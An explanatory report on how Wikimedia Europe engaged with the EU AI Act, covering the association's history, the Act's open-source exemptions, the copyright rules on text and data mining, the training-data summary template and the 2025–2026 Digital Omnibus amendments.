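# Wikimedia Europe and the EU AI Act

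## What Wikimedia Europe is and what the AI Act regulates

Wikimedia Europe is the association of the European organisations that support Wikipedia and its sister projects. It is based in Brussels, where its staff follow EU legislation and press for changes on behalf of the volunteers who write and maintain those projects. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024.

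The Act matters to Wikipedia in three ways. Volunteers build AI tools for the Wikimedia projects and rely on openly licensed software, so duties written for companies could also apply to them. Developers of large language models, who commonly train them on Wikipedia, must publish a summary of their training material. Those developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, the issue that first brought Wikimedians to Brussels. That law determines when anyone may copy a work for automated analysis.

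### From copyright defeats to a Brussels association

The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit in the United States, hosts Wikipedia. The affiliates are independent organisations of Wikimedians: national chapters, such as Wikimedia Deutschland in Germany, and smaller user groups. In April 2013, a board member of the German chapter argued in *Wikimedia and the (political) meaning of free knowledge* (Becker, 2013) that talking to national politicians was at best half the job, since the rules that hampered free knowledge increasingly came from the EU. Wikimedia projects used 48,431 images from NASA and none from the European Space Agency. Wikipedia could not show the Atomium in Brussels because Belgium lacked "freedom of panorama", the copyright exception that lets people publish photographs of buildings and artworks in public places.

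Dimitar Dimitrov, who became the movement's lobbyist in Brussels and is now Wikimedia Europe's policy director, remembers mainly frustration. Dimitrov, in *Wikimedia Norge + Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU = More Free Knowledge in Europe*, lists three setbacks. EU lawmakers had lengthened copyright in musical recordings. They had found only a "half-baked solution" for orphan works, whose rightsholders nobody can trace. And their rules on collective rights management let artists license works freely only for non-commercial use. (Dimitrov signs his monthly reports "Dimi", and some recent documents, such as COMMUNIA (2025), have him as Dimitar Zagorski.)

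The group that grew out of these defeats, the Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU, dates from 2013, though accounts differ on the month it started. Dimitrov places the kick-off meeting in Brussels in April but gives no year. According to *Big Fat Brussels Meeting*, a notice from Constant, the Brussels arts organisation that hosted the group's third annual gathering, Wikimedians decided in 2013 to meet in the city every year. Wikimedia UK's *Talk:Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU statement of intent*, a discussion page from December 2013, records that five chapters (German, British, Swedish, Dutch and Belgian) met in November, adopted the name and drafted the group's founding Statement of Intent. A first gathering in April and a founding text in November would fit all three accounts.

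The Statement of Intent aimed to secure freedom of panorama, a public domain for works that public bodies produce, and a right to use orphan works. Six chapters had signed by 13 December 2013, and the British chapter announced its own signature on 1 January 2014. One commenter on the British page had objected that lobbying was tangential to the chapter's mission and that other groups did it better. The commenter also warned that the planned pool of experts might never exceed three or four people unless chapters paid staff to fill it. That estimate has proved fairly accurate. The group entered the EU's lobby register on 29 January 2014, according to LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Europe (WMEU)*. The Foundation has had its own entry since 3 March 2014, according to LobbyFacts' *Wikimedia Foundation*.

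Freedom of panorama, a copyright exception for photographs of public artworks, became the early test of Wikimedia's strength. In *Public artworks and the freedom of panorama controversy*, Dulong de Rosnay and Langlais (2017) found that Wikipedia was almost alone on the users' side, without support from social media platforms or the press. Both disclose ties to the campaign, one as a co-founder of COMMUNIA, an association for the public domain, and the other as a member of Wikimedia France. They trace Wikipedia's isolation to its Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse its content, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations under the same terms. An exception limited to non-commercial photographs is therefore of little use to Wikipedia. In June 2016 Belgium adopted an exception that covers commercial use, while France adopted one that does not.

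The Commission left the subject out of the copyright reform it proposed in September 2016. Dimitrov also worried that the proposal's provision on text and data mining might endanger Wikimedia's automated use of census data and medical journals. Wikimedians were therefore arguing about the mining rules years before companies relied on them as the legal basis for training language models in Europe.

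After years of talks about turning the advocacy group into a formal association, several chapters resolved in 2021 to go ahead if at least six affiliates joined. On 20 July 2022, representatives of 21 affiliates committed to founding Wikimedia Europe, though Wikimedia Deutschland's *A strong political signal* gives the number as 22. Belgium formally recognised the association on 13 January 2023. Christian Humborg, then one of the German chapter's executive directors, gave three practical reasons for the change: politicians recognise the name Wikimedia but not the acronym FKAGEU; an association can apply for EU funds, which the old group could not; and formal statutes now define who is a member and how members take decisions.

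### Members, money and the Wikimedia Foundation

In 2025 Wikimedia Europe had 31 member affiliates, five staff and a budget of €800,000. The year before, it had reported 29 affiliates and a budget of €542,000. The advocacy group's last budget, for 2022, was €217,000, of which Wikimedia Deutschland provided €140,000 by paying for staff. Wikimedia Europe's affiliates vary greatly in size; in the register entry, the German chapter has 90,000 members and the Latvian user group has five.

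These are small sums for Brussels. Digital companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying there, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory count cited in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a June 2026 analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). Wikimedia Europe's entire budget, which also pays for fundraising help and support to members, is about 0.5 per cent of that.

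Two of the five staff work on policy: Dimitrov and Michele Failla, a legal adviser. Only Dimitrov's brief includes AI, as "copyright & AI", alongside child protection, disinformation and platform regulation. Anna Mazgal is executive director, and PublicSpaces' *Anna Mazgal* still lists her in that post in 2026. The members hold a general assembly twice a year, once in Prague and once online, and elect four of the five board members. Claudia Garád of Wikimedia Austria is president for 2025 to 2027. The fifth board member, Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, is appointed, according to Open Future's *Alek Tarkowski joins the Board of Wikimedia Europe* (2025).

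That seat and a trademark agreement tie the association to the Foundation, but the two are legally separate. The Foundation is much larger, with a budget of €165 million for the year to June 2023. It runs the servers and so has the legal duties of a host. Wikipedia counts as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the Foundation is responsible for its compliance. The two organisations sometimes draft replies to the Commission together and sometimes file their own.

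Wikimedia Europe is less clearly separate from allied groups. Alek Tarkowski, secretary of its board, is director of strategy at Open Future, a think tank for the digital commons. Dimitrov was vice-president of COMMUNIA until his term ended in 2025 (COMMUNIA, *Dimitar Dimitrov*). An argument that appears in papers from all three organisations may well have started with the same few people, so it is hard to credit any one organisation with a change in the law.

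### Reports, replies and the Wikipedia Test

The association's most regular product is its monitoring report, a monthly digest sent to a public mailing list. According to the archive of these digests, Wikimedia's *EU policy/Monitor*, they are meant to brief the community and chapter staff on events in Brussels. Officials, journalists and some of Wikimedia's opponents also subscribe. In the spring 2025 issue, which Dimitrov signed as Dimi (2025), each news item ends with a paragraph on why it matters for Wikimedia.

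Much of the direct lobbying consists of written replies to Commission consultations. In early 2026, for instance, Wikimedia Europe supported a right for researchers to republish publicly funded work. It also signs papers with allies. The February 2026 digest from Wikimedia Europe (2026) describes a one-page paper with Creative Commons and COMMUNIA that opposes letting public bodies charge different users different prices for their data. Data priced this way could not carry a standard free licence, because those licences grant everyone the same rights. The register entry, in a version from around May 2024, shows only one meeting with senior Commission officials since November 2014, a video call about platform law in September 2021 with a member of Commissioner Thierry Breton's staff.

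An argument called the "Wikipedia Test" recurs in this work. Dimitrov (2025), in *Wikimedia Europe monitors access to free knowledge in Brussels*, says roughly that a new law is not good if it makes it harder for Wikipedia or similar non-profit, community-led projects to exist. Mallory Knodel proposed the idea at the Internet Governance Forum in 2023. Wikimedia Europe suggested it in a reply to the Commission in spring 2025, and that June the Wikimedia Foundation published it as a short set of questions for legislators, *The Wikipedia Test* (2025).

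Dimitrov applies the test to three cases:

- Commission guidelines on child protection recommend that strangers should not easily find or contact minors' accounts. This does not fit a site where strangers write articles together.
- The European Media Freedom Act makes very large platforms wait 24 hours before they restrict posts by self-declared media outlets. Wikipedia's volunteers moderate content themselves, and the Act's carve-out for projects like theirs is vague.
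- Some national heritage laws restrict the use of works whose copyright has expired. Italy sued the toymaker Ravensburger over a jigsaw puzzle of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*.

A sceptic could object that a law may be worth having even if it inconveniences Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation answers that a law that harms Wikipedia will in many cases also harm other community-run sites and open resources. This is plausible for platform law, where legislators may think only of Facebook or TikTok, but it applies only partly to AI. The test can show whether the AI Act burdens volunteers. It gives much less guidance on whether companies should be free to train on Wikipedia, because there Wikipedia is training data and not the regulated service.

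AI was long a minor item on the association's agenda. In October 2021, six months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, it was eighth of nine files on the Free Knowledge Advocacy Group EU's *EU policy* page, well below platform law and copyright. In the 2025 priorities it was third of five, after child protection and content moderation and ahead of data protection and geoblocking. The order may not be a strict ranking, but the priorities were also less definite about AI than about child protection, where Wikimedia Europe held that only the highest-risk platforms should have to verify ages. On AI, it listed topics (copyright, attribution, moderation tools, training, the economics of knowledge) and described its task for the year as pulling "these loose threads" into one strategy, when the AI Act had already been law for months. Members discussed AI at their April 2025 assembly, according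 to Wikimedia Czech Republic's *Wikimedia Europe in Prague*.

### How the AI Act came about and what it covers

An EU regulation applies directly as law in every member state, while a directive sets aims that each state must write into its own law. The Commission drafts the proposal for both. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, which represents national governments, then each settle on a position. Negotiators for the three institutions work out a common text in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both adopt the result. A lobby group can therefore answer the Commission's consultations, suggest amendments to members of Parliament, or try to persuade governments. Governments are hard to reach from an office in Brussels, and according to the notice for the advocacy group's third annual meeting, a network of national chapters would help most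 with the Council.

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's briefing, names three regulated categories:

- Prohibited practices include social scoring and some forms of manipulation. Nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU.
- High-risk systems are those that serve a purpose on the Act's list, such as recruitment or school admissions, or that act as safety components in certain regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and assess conformity before putting the system on the market.
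- Limited-risk systems bring duties of openness. People must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, for example, and deepfakes need a label.

The Act imposes hardly any requirements on most other systems. The same software can change category depending on its use. For example, a program that ranks recipes is outside all three categories, but it would be high-risk if it were used to rank job applicants.

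Sorting by use works badly for a large language model, which has many uses. During the negotiations, lawmakers therefore added separate rules for "general-purpose AI models". Developers of these models must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, such as safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some openly licensed systems and models are exempt from some of the Act's requirements.

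| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council settles its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament settles its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
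| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes amendments, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal on the amendments |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the amendments |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |

The Omnibus went through the same procedure quickly. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, says it aims to solve practical problems and lighten the regulatory burden. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028. Sources disagree about how much else changed. Kennedys reads the proposal as changing timing and procedure but not the risk categories, while PISM thinks it weakens the Act under pressure from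 the United States and the technology industry. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the May 2026 deal also made a few substantive changes, including new prohibitions. The dates of adoption and entry into force come from AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator.

Wikimedia Europe put its effort into the Commission's second, general omnibus on data law rather than the AI omnibus. The association's reply, described in its February 2026 digest, deals with the definition of personal data and the reuse of government data. On the AI omnibus, the digest reports only that Parliament and the Council were moving quickly.

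### The two text-and-data-mining exceptions

The 2019 copyright directive contains the main rules on whether a developer may copy a protected work for training; the AI Act does not decide this. The directive resulted from the reform that Dimitrov had criticised in 2016. It defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Mining usually involves copying, which normally needs the rightsholder's permission. Two of the directive's articles lift that requirement for works that the user can lawfully access.

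Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries and museums, when they mine text and data for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot forbid this, and any contract term forbidding it is unenforceable.

Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, and allows mining for any purpose. Users may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. However, the rightsholder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine the work. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate reservation, so that a crawler can detect it. A company then needs permission to mine the work, but a university doing research under Article 3 does not.

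Lawmakers wrote the directive before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, and people have since disputed whether training a generative model counts as mining. The AI Act treats Article 4 as relevant to training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that includes a way to identify and comply with opt-outs.

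## How the AI Act treats volunteer projects and open-source AI

### Wikimedia in the negotiations, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal came sooner than Wikimedia's policy staff had expected. In their April 2021 report, Anna Mazgal and Dimi Dimitrov wrote that it could lead to sensible general rules or to "a bureaucratic hell for everyone". They expected a big lobbying fight over the list of high-risk uses and promised to look very closely at one entry, education. They gave no reason, but schools use Wikipedia, so it mattered how broadly lawmakers would define education.

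The May 2021 report, from the group that later became Wikimedia Europe, opens with a more definite aim, to "push for open source AI in the public sector". The idea was current in Brussels. *Challenges and limits of an open source approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Theben, Gunderson and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European Parliament from the same month, listed transparency, easier auditing and greater public trust among the advantages of open-source AI. But the report's item on the AI proposal does not mention the aim, and says only that the staff were analysing the text and discussing what Wikimedia could and should address. The reports of October 2022, November 2023 and February 2024, which cover the AI Act in more detail, do not mention the aim either.

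Wikimedia's index lists the Act as one of five highlights in the October 2021 monthly report, behind the two big platform laws. A year later, the staff thought that the machine-learning tools that Wikimedia organisations built, or that ran on Wikimedia projects, were not high-risk. They held this view until the end, though in October 2022 they added a caveat because Parliament and the Council were rewording the definitions.

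Parliament wrote its open-source exemption in 2023, but the index lists no AI item among its highlights from January to October of that year. The highlights are not a full record of the staff's work, but they show its main subjects, which were platform law, child protection, media freedom and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and devices. In arguing for free software under the Cyber Resilience Act, the staff wanted the rules to apply to those who put software on the market, not those who write it, and to explicitly exclude non-profits and very small firms. Wikimedia therefore had a detailed position on the legal burdens of free software, but used it on that law rather than on the AI Act.

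By November 2023 the negotiations on the AI Act were stuck, and Parliament's staff had walked out of a meeting. Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. Germany, France and Italy wanted duties only where someone used such a model for a high-risk purpose. Dimitrov and Failla expected neither outcome to have direct and immediate effects on Wikimedia, because its projects would not be high-risk and it did not develop foundation models. They described Wikimedia as "a participant in the conversation". In February 2024, after negotiators had reached a deal, they again found that no AI system used by or on Wikimedia projects appeared to be high-risk.

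These reports show that the organisation followed the AI Act closely but campaigned on it little, though a digest can omit things. The April 2021 issue lists three kinds of amendment to the Data Governance Act that the staff would support, but none of the reports described here contains such a list for the AI Act. This was a defensible choice, since the staff was small and several platform laws were under negotiation.

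The final text also supports their reading of the high-risk list. The education entry covers systems that decide admissions, grade students, steer them to a level of schooling or monitor exams for cheating. An encyclopedia does none of this, even if students read it. If a school used a Wikimedia model that rates article quality to grade essays, the system would be high-risk, but under Article 25 of the Act the provider's legal duties would pass to the school because it had changed the system's purpose.

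### How the open-source exemption came about

The Commission's draft had no exemption for open-source AI. Parliament added one, as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025) notes. Its position of June 2023 exempted "AI components" under free and open-source licences, unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The exemption excluded foundation models. Their developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, document the model and register it in an EU database, whatever the licence. The exemption would therefore have covered a hobbyist who published a small classifier, but not a university group that published a language model, which would have had much the same duties as a large company.

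LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI, warned in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that duties for foundation models could stifle open research. The code-hosting company GitHub began lobbying on the Act in 2021, and its chief executive told policymakers in Brussels that developers should be exempt, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*.

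The best-known joint effort was EleutherAI's July 2023 paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future also signed. The signatories argued that sharing software, datasets and models lets academics, regulators and the public examine a system's shortcomings, and that much research on bias and safety depends on this access. They asked lawmakers to confirm that publishing components in a public repository does not trigger the Act's duties, to allow limited tests in real conditions, and to set lighter duties for open foundation models. Wikimedia Europe did not sign the paper, though two of its close allies did.

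### What the exemption covers

The final law has separate rules for systems and models. A model is the trained component, such as a language model. A system is a working product built around a model, such as a chatbot.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices, or have transparency duties under Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, goes further and argues that the exemption is largely formal, because an open system outside those three categories would have had almost no duties anyway.

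Article 53(2), which covers general-purpose models, makes more of a difference. It applies to developers who release a model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training), and information on its architecture and use. These developers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. The rationale is that an open release already discloses much of this information. An open release may not reveal the training data, however, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

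*What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), written for the Linux Foundation, explains the last two ways the Act eases its requirements, which are smaller than the others.

| Provision | Who benefits | What they need not do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | Makers of open-source AI systems | Comply with the Act | No relief for high-risk, prohibited or Article 50 systems |
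| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models | Sign a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system that uses them | The maker of that system keeps its own duties |
| Article 53(2) | Developers of open general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model | Copyright policy and training-data summary remain; no relief for systemic risk |
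| Article 54(6) | The same developers, if based outside the EU | Appoint a representative in the EU | No relief for systemic risk |

Under Recital 103, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the exemption does not cover components that someone sells or otherwise monetises. Putting a component in an open repository does not count as monetising it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes that the guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement. Wikimedians likewise do not count text and pictures as open if the licence allows only non-commercial use.

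### The case against a broader exemption

One argument against wider exemptions in the Act is that the harm from a high-risk system does not depend on its licence. A recruitment program that wrongly rejects older applicants harms them just as much whether or not anyone can read its code. Open code may help a researcher find the fault, but only after the program has been in use, and only if someone looks. Mozilla, the open-source developer that makes the Firefox browser, accepted part of this argument when it asked in *Openness and AI* how regulation could encourage open source without excusing it from necessary compliance.

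Once developers publish a powerful model's weights, they cannot recall them, and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards away. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a reply to a Commission consultation by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that openness and safety are compatible but that combining them takes deliberate investment, for example in monitoring AI incidents and sharing threat intelligence. It also warns that time to set up such safeguards is running short as models improve. These concerns support withholding the exemption from the most capable models, as Article 53(2) does, but have little bearing on small volunteer tools.

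A generous exemption also gives companies a reason to call a model "open source" when its licence is restrictive. In April 2025 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about such mislabelling and its consequences for enforcement. The guidelines that followed in July are strict about licences. This protects projects like Wikimedia's, because lawmakers would have had a reason to remove the exemption for everyone if large companies could exploit it.

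### Two volunteer tools under the Act

The following example is invented, and a regulator might decide some of its points differently. Suppose a group of volunteers writes a program that estimates how likely each new Wikipedia edit is to be vandalism. The program puts suspicious edits in a queue for other volunteers to check. The group publishes everything under a free licence.

The program learned from past edits, so it is an AI system. A filter that blocks a fixed list of swear words would not be, because people wrote all of its rules. The group may be the program's provider, since the definition covers those who supply a system for free. The volunteers who work through the queue may be deployers. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Unpaid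 patrolling is not professional, but it may not be personal either. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a church volunteer's web page was not a purely personal activity, because anyone on the internet could read it. A court could reach the same conclusion about editing Wikipedia.

The answer makes no practical difference for this tool. Flagging vandalism is not on the high-risk list. The closest entry covers systems that monitor people's performance at work, and Wikipedia's volunteers have no employment relationship with it. The tool writes no text, so the labelling duty does not apply. If it also sent automatic warnings, editors would have to be able to tell that they were dealing with a machine, which a clearly marked bot account should ensure. Apart from that duty, Article 2(12) exempts the tool.

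If the group builds a second tool that drafts article text with an open language model, this is still not a high-risk use. That holds even if the article is about medicine or an election, because the high-risk list covers systems meant to influence how people vote, not systems that describe the vote. But the tool generates text, so Article 50 applies, and the open-source exemption does not remove its duties. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act and copyright*, the Apache Software Foundation's guide for its volunteer programmers.

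Article 50 gives providers and deployers separate duties. Providers must mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt, which would cover a spelling corrector but probably not a program that writes whole paragraphs. Whether volunteers count as providers is debatable, because "placing on the market" requires a commercial activity but the definition of the alternative, "putting into service", does not.

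The deployer must disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform people on matters of public interest. An article on a vaccine would surely count, while one on an obscure pop single might not. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An editor who checks the draft against its sources before saving it meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia but does not edit it, so the responsible person would have to be the volunteer, who often writes under a pseudonym. A volunteer probably qualifies, since the Act accepts a natural person in this role. An editor who pastes in a draft without reading it cannot rely on the exception.

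The group might also train the language model further on good Wikipedia articles. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this would normally make the volunteers providers of a general-purpose model only if the further training took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. As providers, they would need their own copyright policy and training-data summary.

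A rough calculation shows how far off that is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take an open model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- The Commission's threshold, one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations.
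- Further training on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The volunteers would have to do 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The rules on labelling matter much more to them than the rules on models or high-risk uses, but the staff's reports of November 2023 and February 2024 did not discuss labelling in connection with Wikimedia.

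### The open letter of November 2025

Wikimedia Europe eventually joined a public campaign for open-source AI, though the campaign was about money and procurement, not exemptions. In October 2025 it announced that Wikimedia would back a call for open-source AI in the public interest, ahead of a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The letter went to President Macron, Chancellor Merz and Commission President von der Leyen on 13 November, and the Open Source Initiative published it as *Open letter* (2025). Mozilla coordinated it and more than 40 organisations signed, according to Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI*. The signatories included the German and French Wikimedia chapters, as well as companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, such as Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Red Hat.

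The signatories asked governments and the EU institutions to do five things:

- change public tenders so that they no longer favour proprietary technology
- fund the development and upkeep of open-source AI, partly through a new EU Sovereign Tech Fund
- reserve publicly funded computing capacity for open-source and public-interest AI
- remove barriers to the reuse of public-domain and non-sensitive public-sector data
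- train public bodies and companies to use open-source AI

The request on tenders is close to the aim of May 2021, which had been a single line in a monthly report.

Wikimedia Europe's staff wrote that month that they struggled to name a concrete result of the summit. Wikimedia Europe reported that the Commission's consultation on open digital ecosystems in early 2026 drew more than 1,600 responses, including one that the Wikimedia Foundation submitted after working on it with the association. In February the Commission told a member of Parliament that it had taken the push for open source into account in that consultation. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described this as the industry's push and named Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face as senders of the letter. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) followed in June.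 One of its measures of success is the share of relevant EU digital funding calls that explicitly include open source or open models. This fits the letter's aims, but with so many respondents nobody can say how much Wikimedia Europe's signature contributed.

### A mixed verdict on the Digital Omnibus

Six days after the letter, the Commission proposed the AI omnibus and the general omnibus on data law. In an editorial on the two proposals, Wikimedia Europe found "both positive and negative changes". It later welcomed a browser setting that would replace cookie banners, but objected that the Commission had redefined personal data without properly assessing the effects. Its staff also thought it odd that the general omnibus would make personal data easier to reuse for AI training than for many everyday purposes.

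Dimi explained in January 2026 that the allies had divided the work. COMMUNIA took the rules on open government data, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups to which the German chapter belongs, took data protection. COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* (2025) had already warned that the change to open-data law could undermine the Wikimedia projects. In July, Wikimedia Europe and several national chapters signed COMMUNIA's *Open letter* (2026), which called on the EU to protect standard open licences for public-sector information.

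The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that its lead committees backed the AI omnibus's delay to the high-risk rules in March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, because the technical standards might not be ready in time. Under the May 2026 deal, the rules for listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* objects that the law also weakens some transparency rules, complicates accountability and may move industrial machinery away from the Act's general safeguards. Wikimedia's own tools gain almost nothing from the delay because they were not high-risk anyway.

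## The training-data summary and the Code of Practice

### Parliament's proposal and the October 2023 statement

The AI Act imposes few duties on Wikimedia's volunteers, but it requires companies that train models on Wikipedia to publish a summary of their training data. The idea came from the European Parliament, which proposed in 2023 that developers of generative models publish a "summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". The aim was to make opt-outs work, since authors have little reason to opt out if they do not know that a developer uses their work. COMMUNIA had asked for a transparency rule in April 2023 for the same reason.

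Critics accepted the aim but thought the wording unworkable. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, an analysis of a leaked draft, concluded that nobody could comply if the summary had to list each protected work and its owner. Copyright covers anything with a little originality and needs no registration, ownership can differ from country to country, and ownership records are poor. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, keep the copyright in what they write, so a popular article may have hundreds of owners, most of whom use pseudonyms.

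Wikimedia Europe took a position on 23 October 2023, the day before the fifth trilogue on the Act. COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) presents the text as a joint call with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe. The signatories made four main points:

- Developers should be more open about all their training data, not only the protected part.
- They should not have to "literally list out every item", which the signatories considered impractical and unnecessary for checking opt-outs.
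- Small firms, non-commercial developers and open-source projects should have lighter duties, because heavy ones would leave AI development to a few large companies.
- An independent body, such as the planned AI Office, should work out how to apply the duty.

The surviving copies list different signatories. COMMUNIA's list names COMMUNIA, Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe. A repost of Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) names Creative Commons, its Italian chapter, COMMUNIA and the Polish organisation Centrum Cyfrowe, but not Wikimedia Europe. COMMUNIA's list is the better evidence because Wikimedia Europe is one of its members. The introduction to COMMUNIA's post also names Wikimedia Europe, and that sentence already appears in a December 2023 copy of COMMUNIA's news feed, so nobody added the name years later. Centrum Cyfrowe's *Statement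 on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) gives its membership of both bodies as the reason for its support. Each host probably listed the signatures it had collected.

Wikimedia Europe therefore signed the statement, but hardly publicised the fact. Its October 2023 digest mentions the AI Act only as one of four laws that deal with liability for software, and the November issue does not mention the statement either. The statement is still the clearest position on the Act that the association is known to have taken during the negotiations.

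The signatories' claim that opt-outs do not require an itemised list is only partly convincing. An author who wants to keep a book out of future training needs to know which signals a developer's crawlers obey, and in November 2023 COMMUNIA proposed that developers publish this information. But an author who suspects that a developer ignored the signal needs evidence about a particular work or website, which a general summary may not contain. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* (2023), organisations of journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters asked lawmakers that month to reverse the burden of proof, so that companies would have to prove that their training had complied with the law.

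### What Article 53 requires

The December 2023 deal was closer to the joint statement than to the creators' demand. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duty covers all content, so developers do not have to identify which of it is copyrighted. Under Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Developers can name the main datasets and describe the rest.

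COMMUNIA's *An AI Christmas Miracle* (2023) welcomed both the summary and Article 53(1)(c)'s requirement for a copyright policy, but raised a legal concern about the policy requirement. A recital extends that requirement to every model on the EU market, even those trained elsewhere, and it is unclear how EU copyright law could apply to copying outside the EU.

COMMUNIA thought lawmakers had listened to its calls to cover all training data. Many others lobbied on the same clause, so it is uncertain how much the signatories influenced the result. They got less of what they wanted for small and open developers. The open-source exemption does not remove either duty, and small companies get only a shorter version of one list in the template.

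In February 2024 Dimi and Michele told Wikimedia Europe's readers that developers would have to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data, "which in practice includes freely licensed content". This describes Parliament's version of the Act more than the final one, but the practical point is sound, because authors keep their copyright under a free licence. Even a summary limited to copyrighted material would have had to cover Wikipedia. They also told readers to be happy that copyright came up nowhere else in the Act. They were wrong, because the duty to have a copyright policy is in the same article of the Act as the summary requirement.

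### The Commission's template

The Commission published the template, which developers must use, on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. It had received more than 430 replies to a 2024 consultation, including one from COMMUNIA, and comments from 111 organisations on its later plans.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the rough amount of each type of data, such as text or images. The template offers three size ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The second part lists the sources. The third describes how the developer handled opt-outs and illegal content.

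How much a developer must reveal depends on the source of the data. It must name large public datasets, but need say little about data it licensed from rightsholders. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge. If it crawled websites itself, it must name its crawlers and give the period of collection and the kinds of site they visited. It must also list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. If each crawled 2 million domains, a large company would list 200,000 and a small one 1,000.

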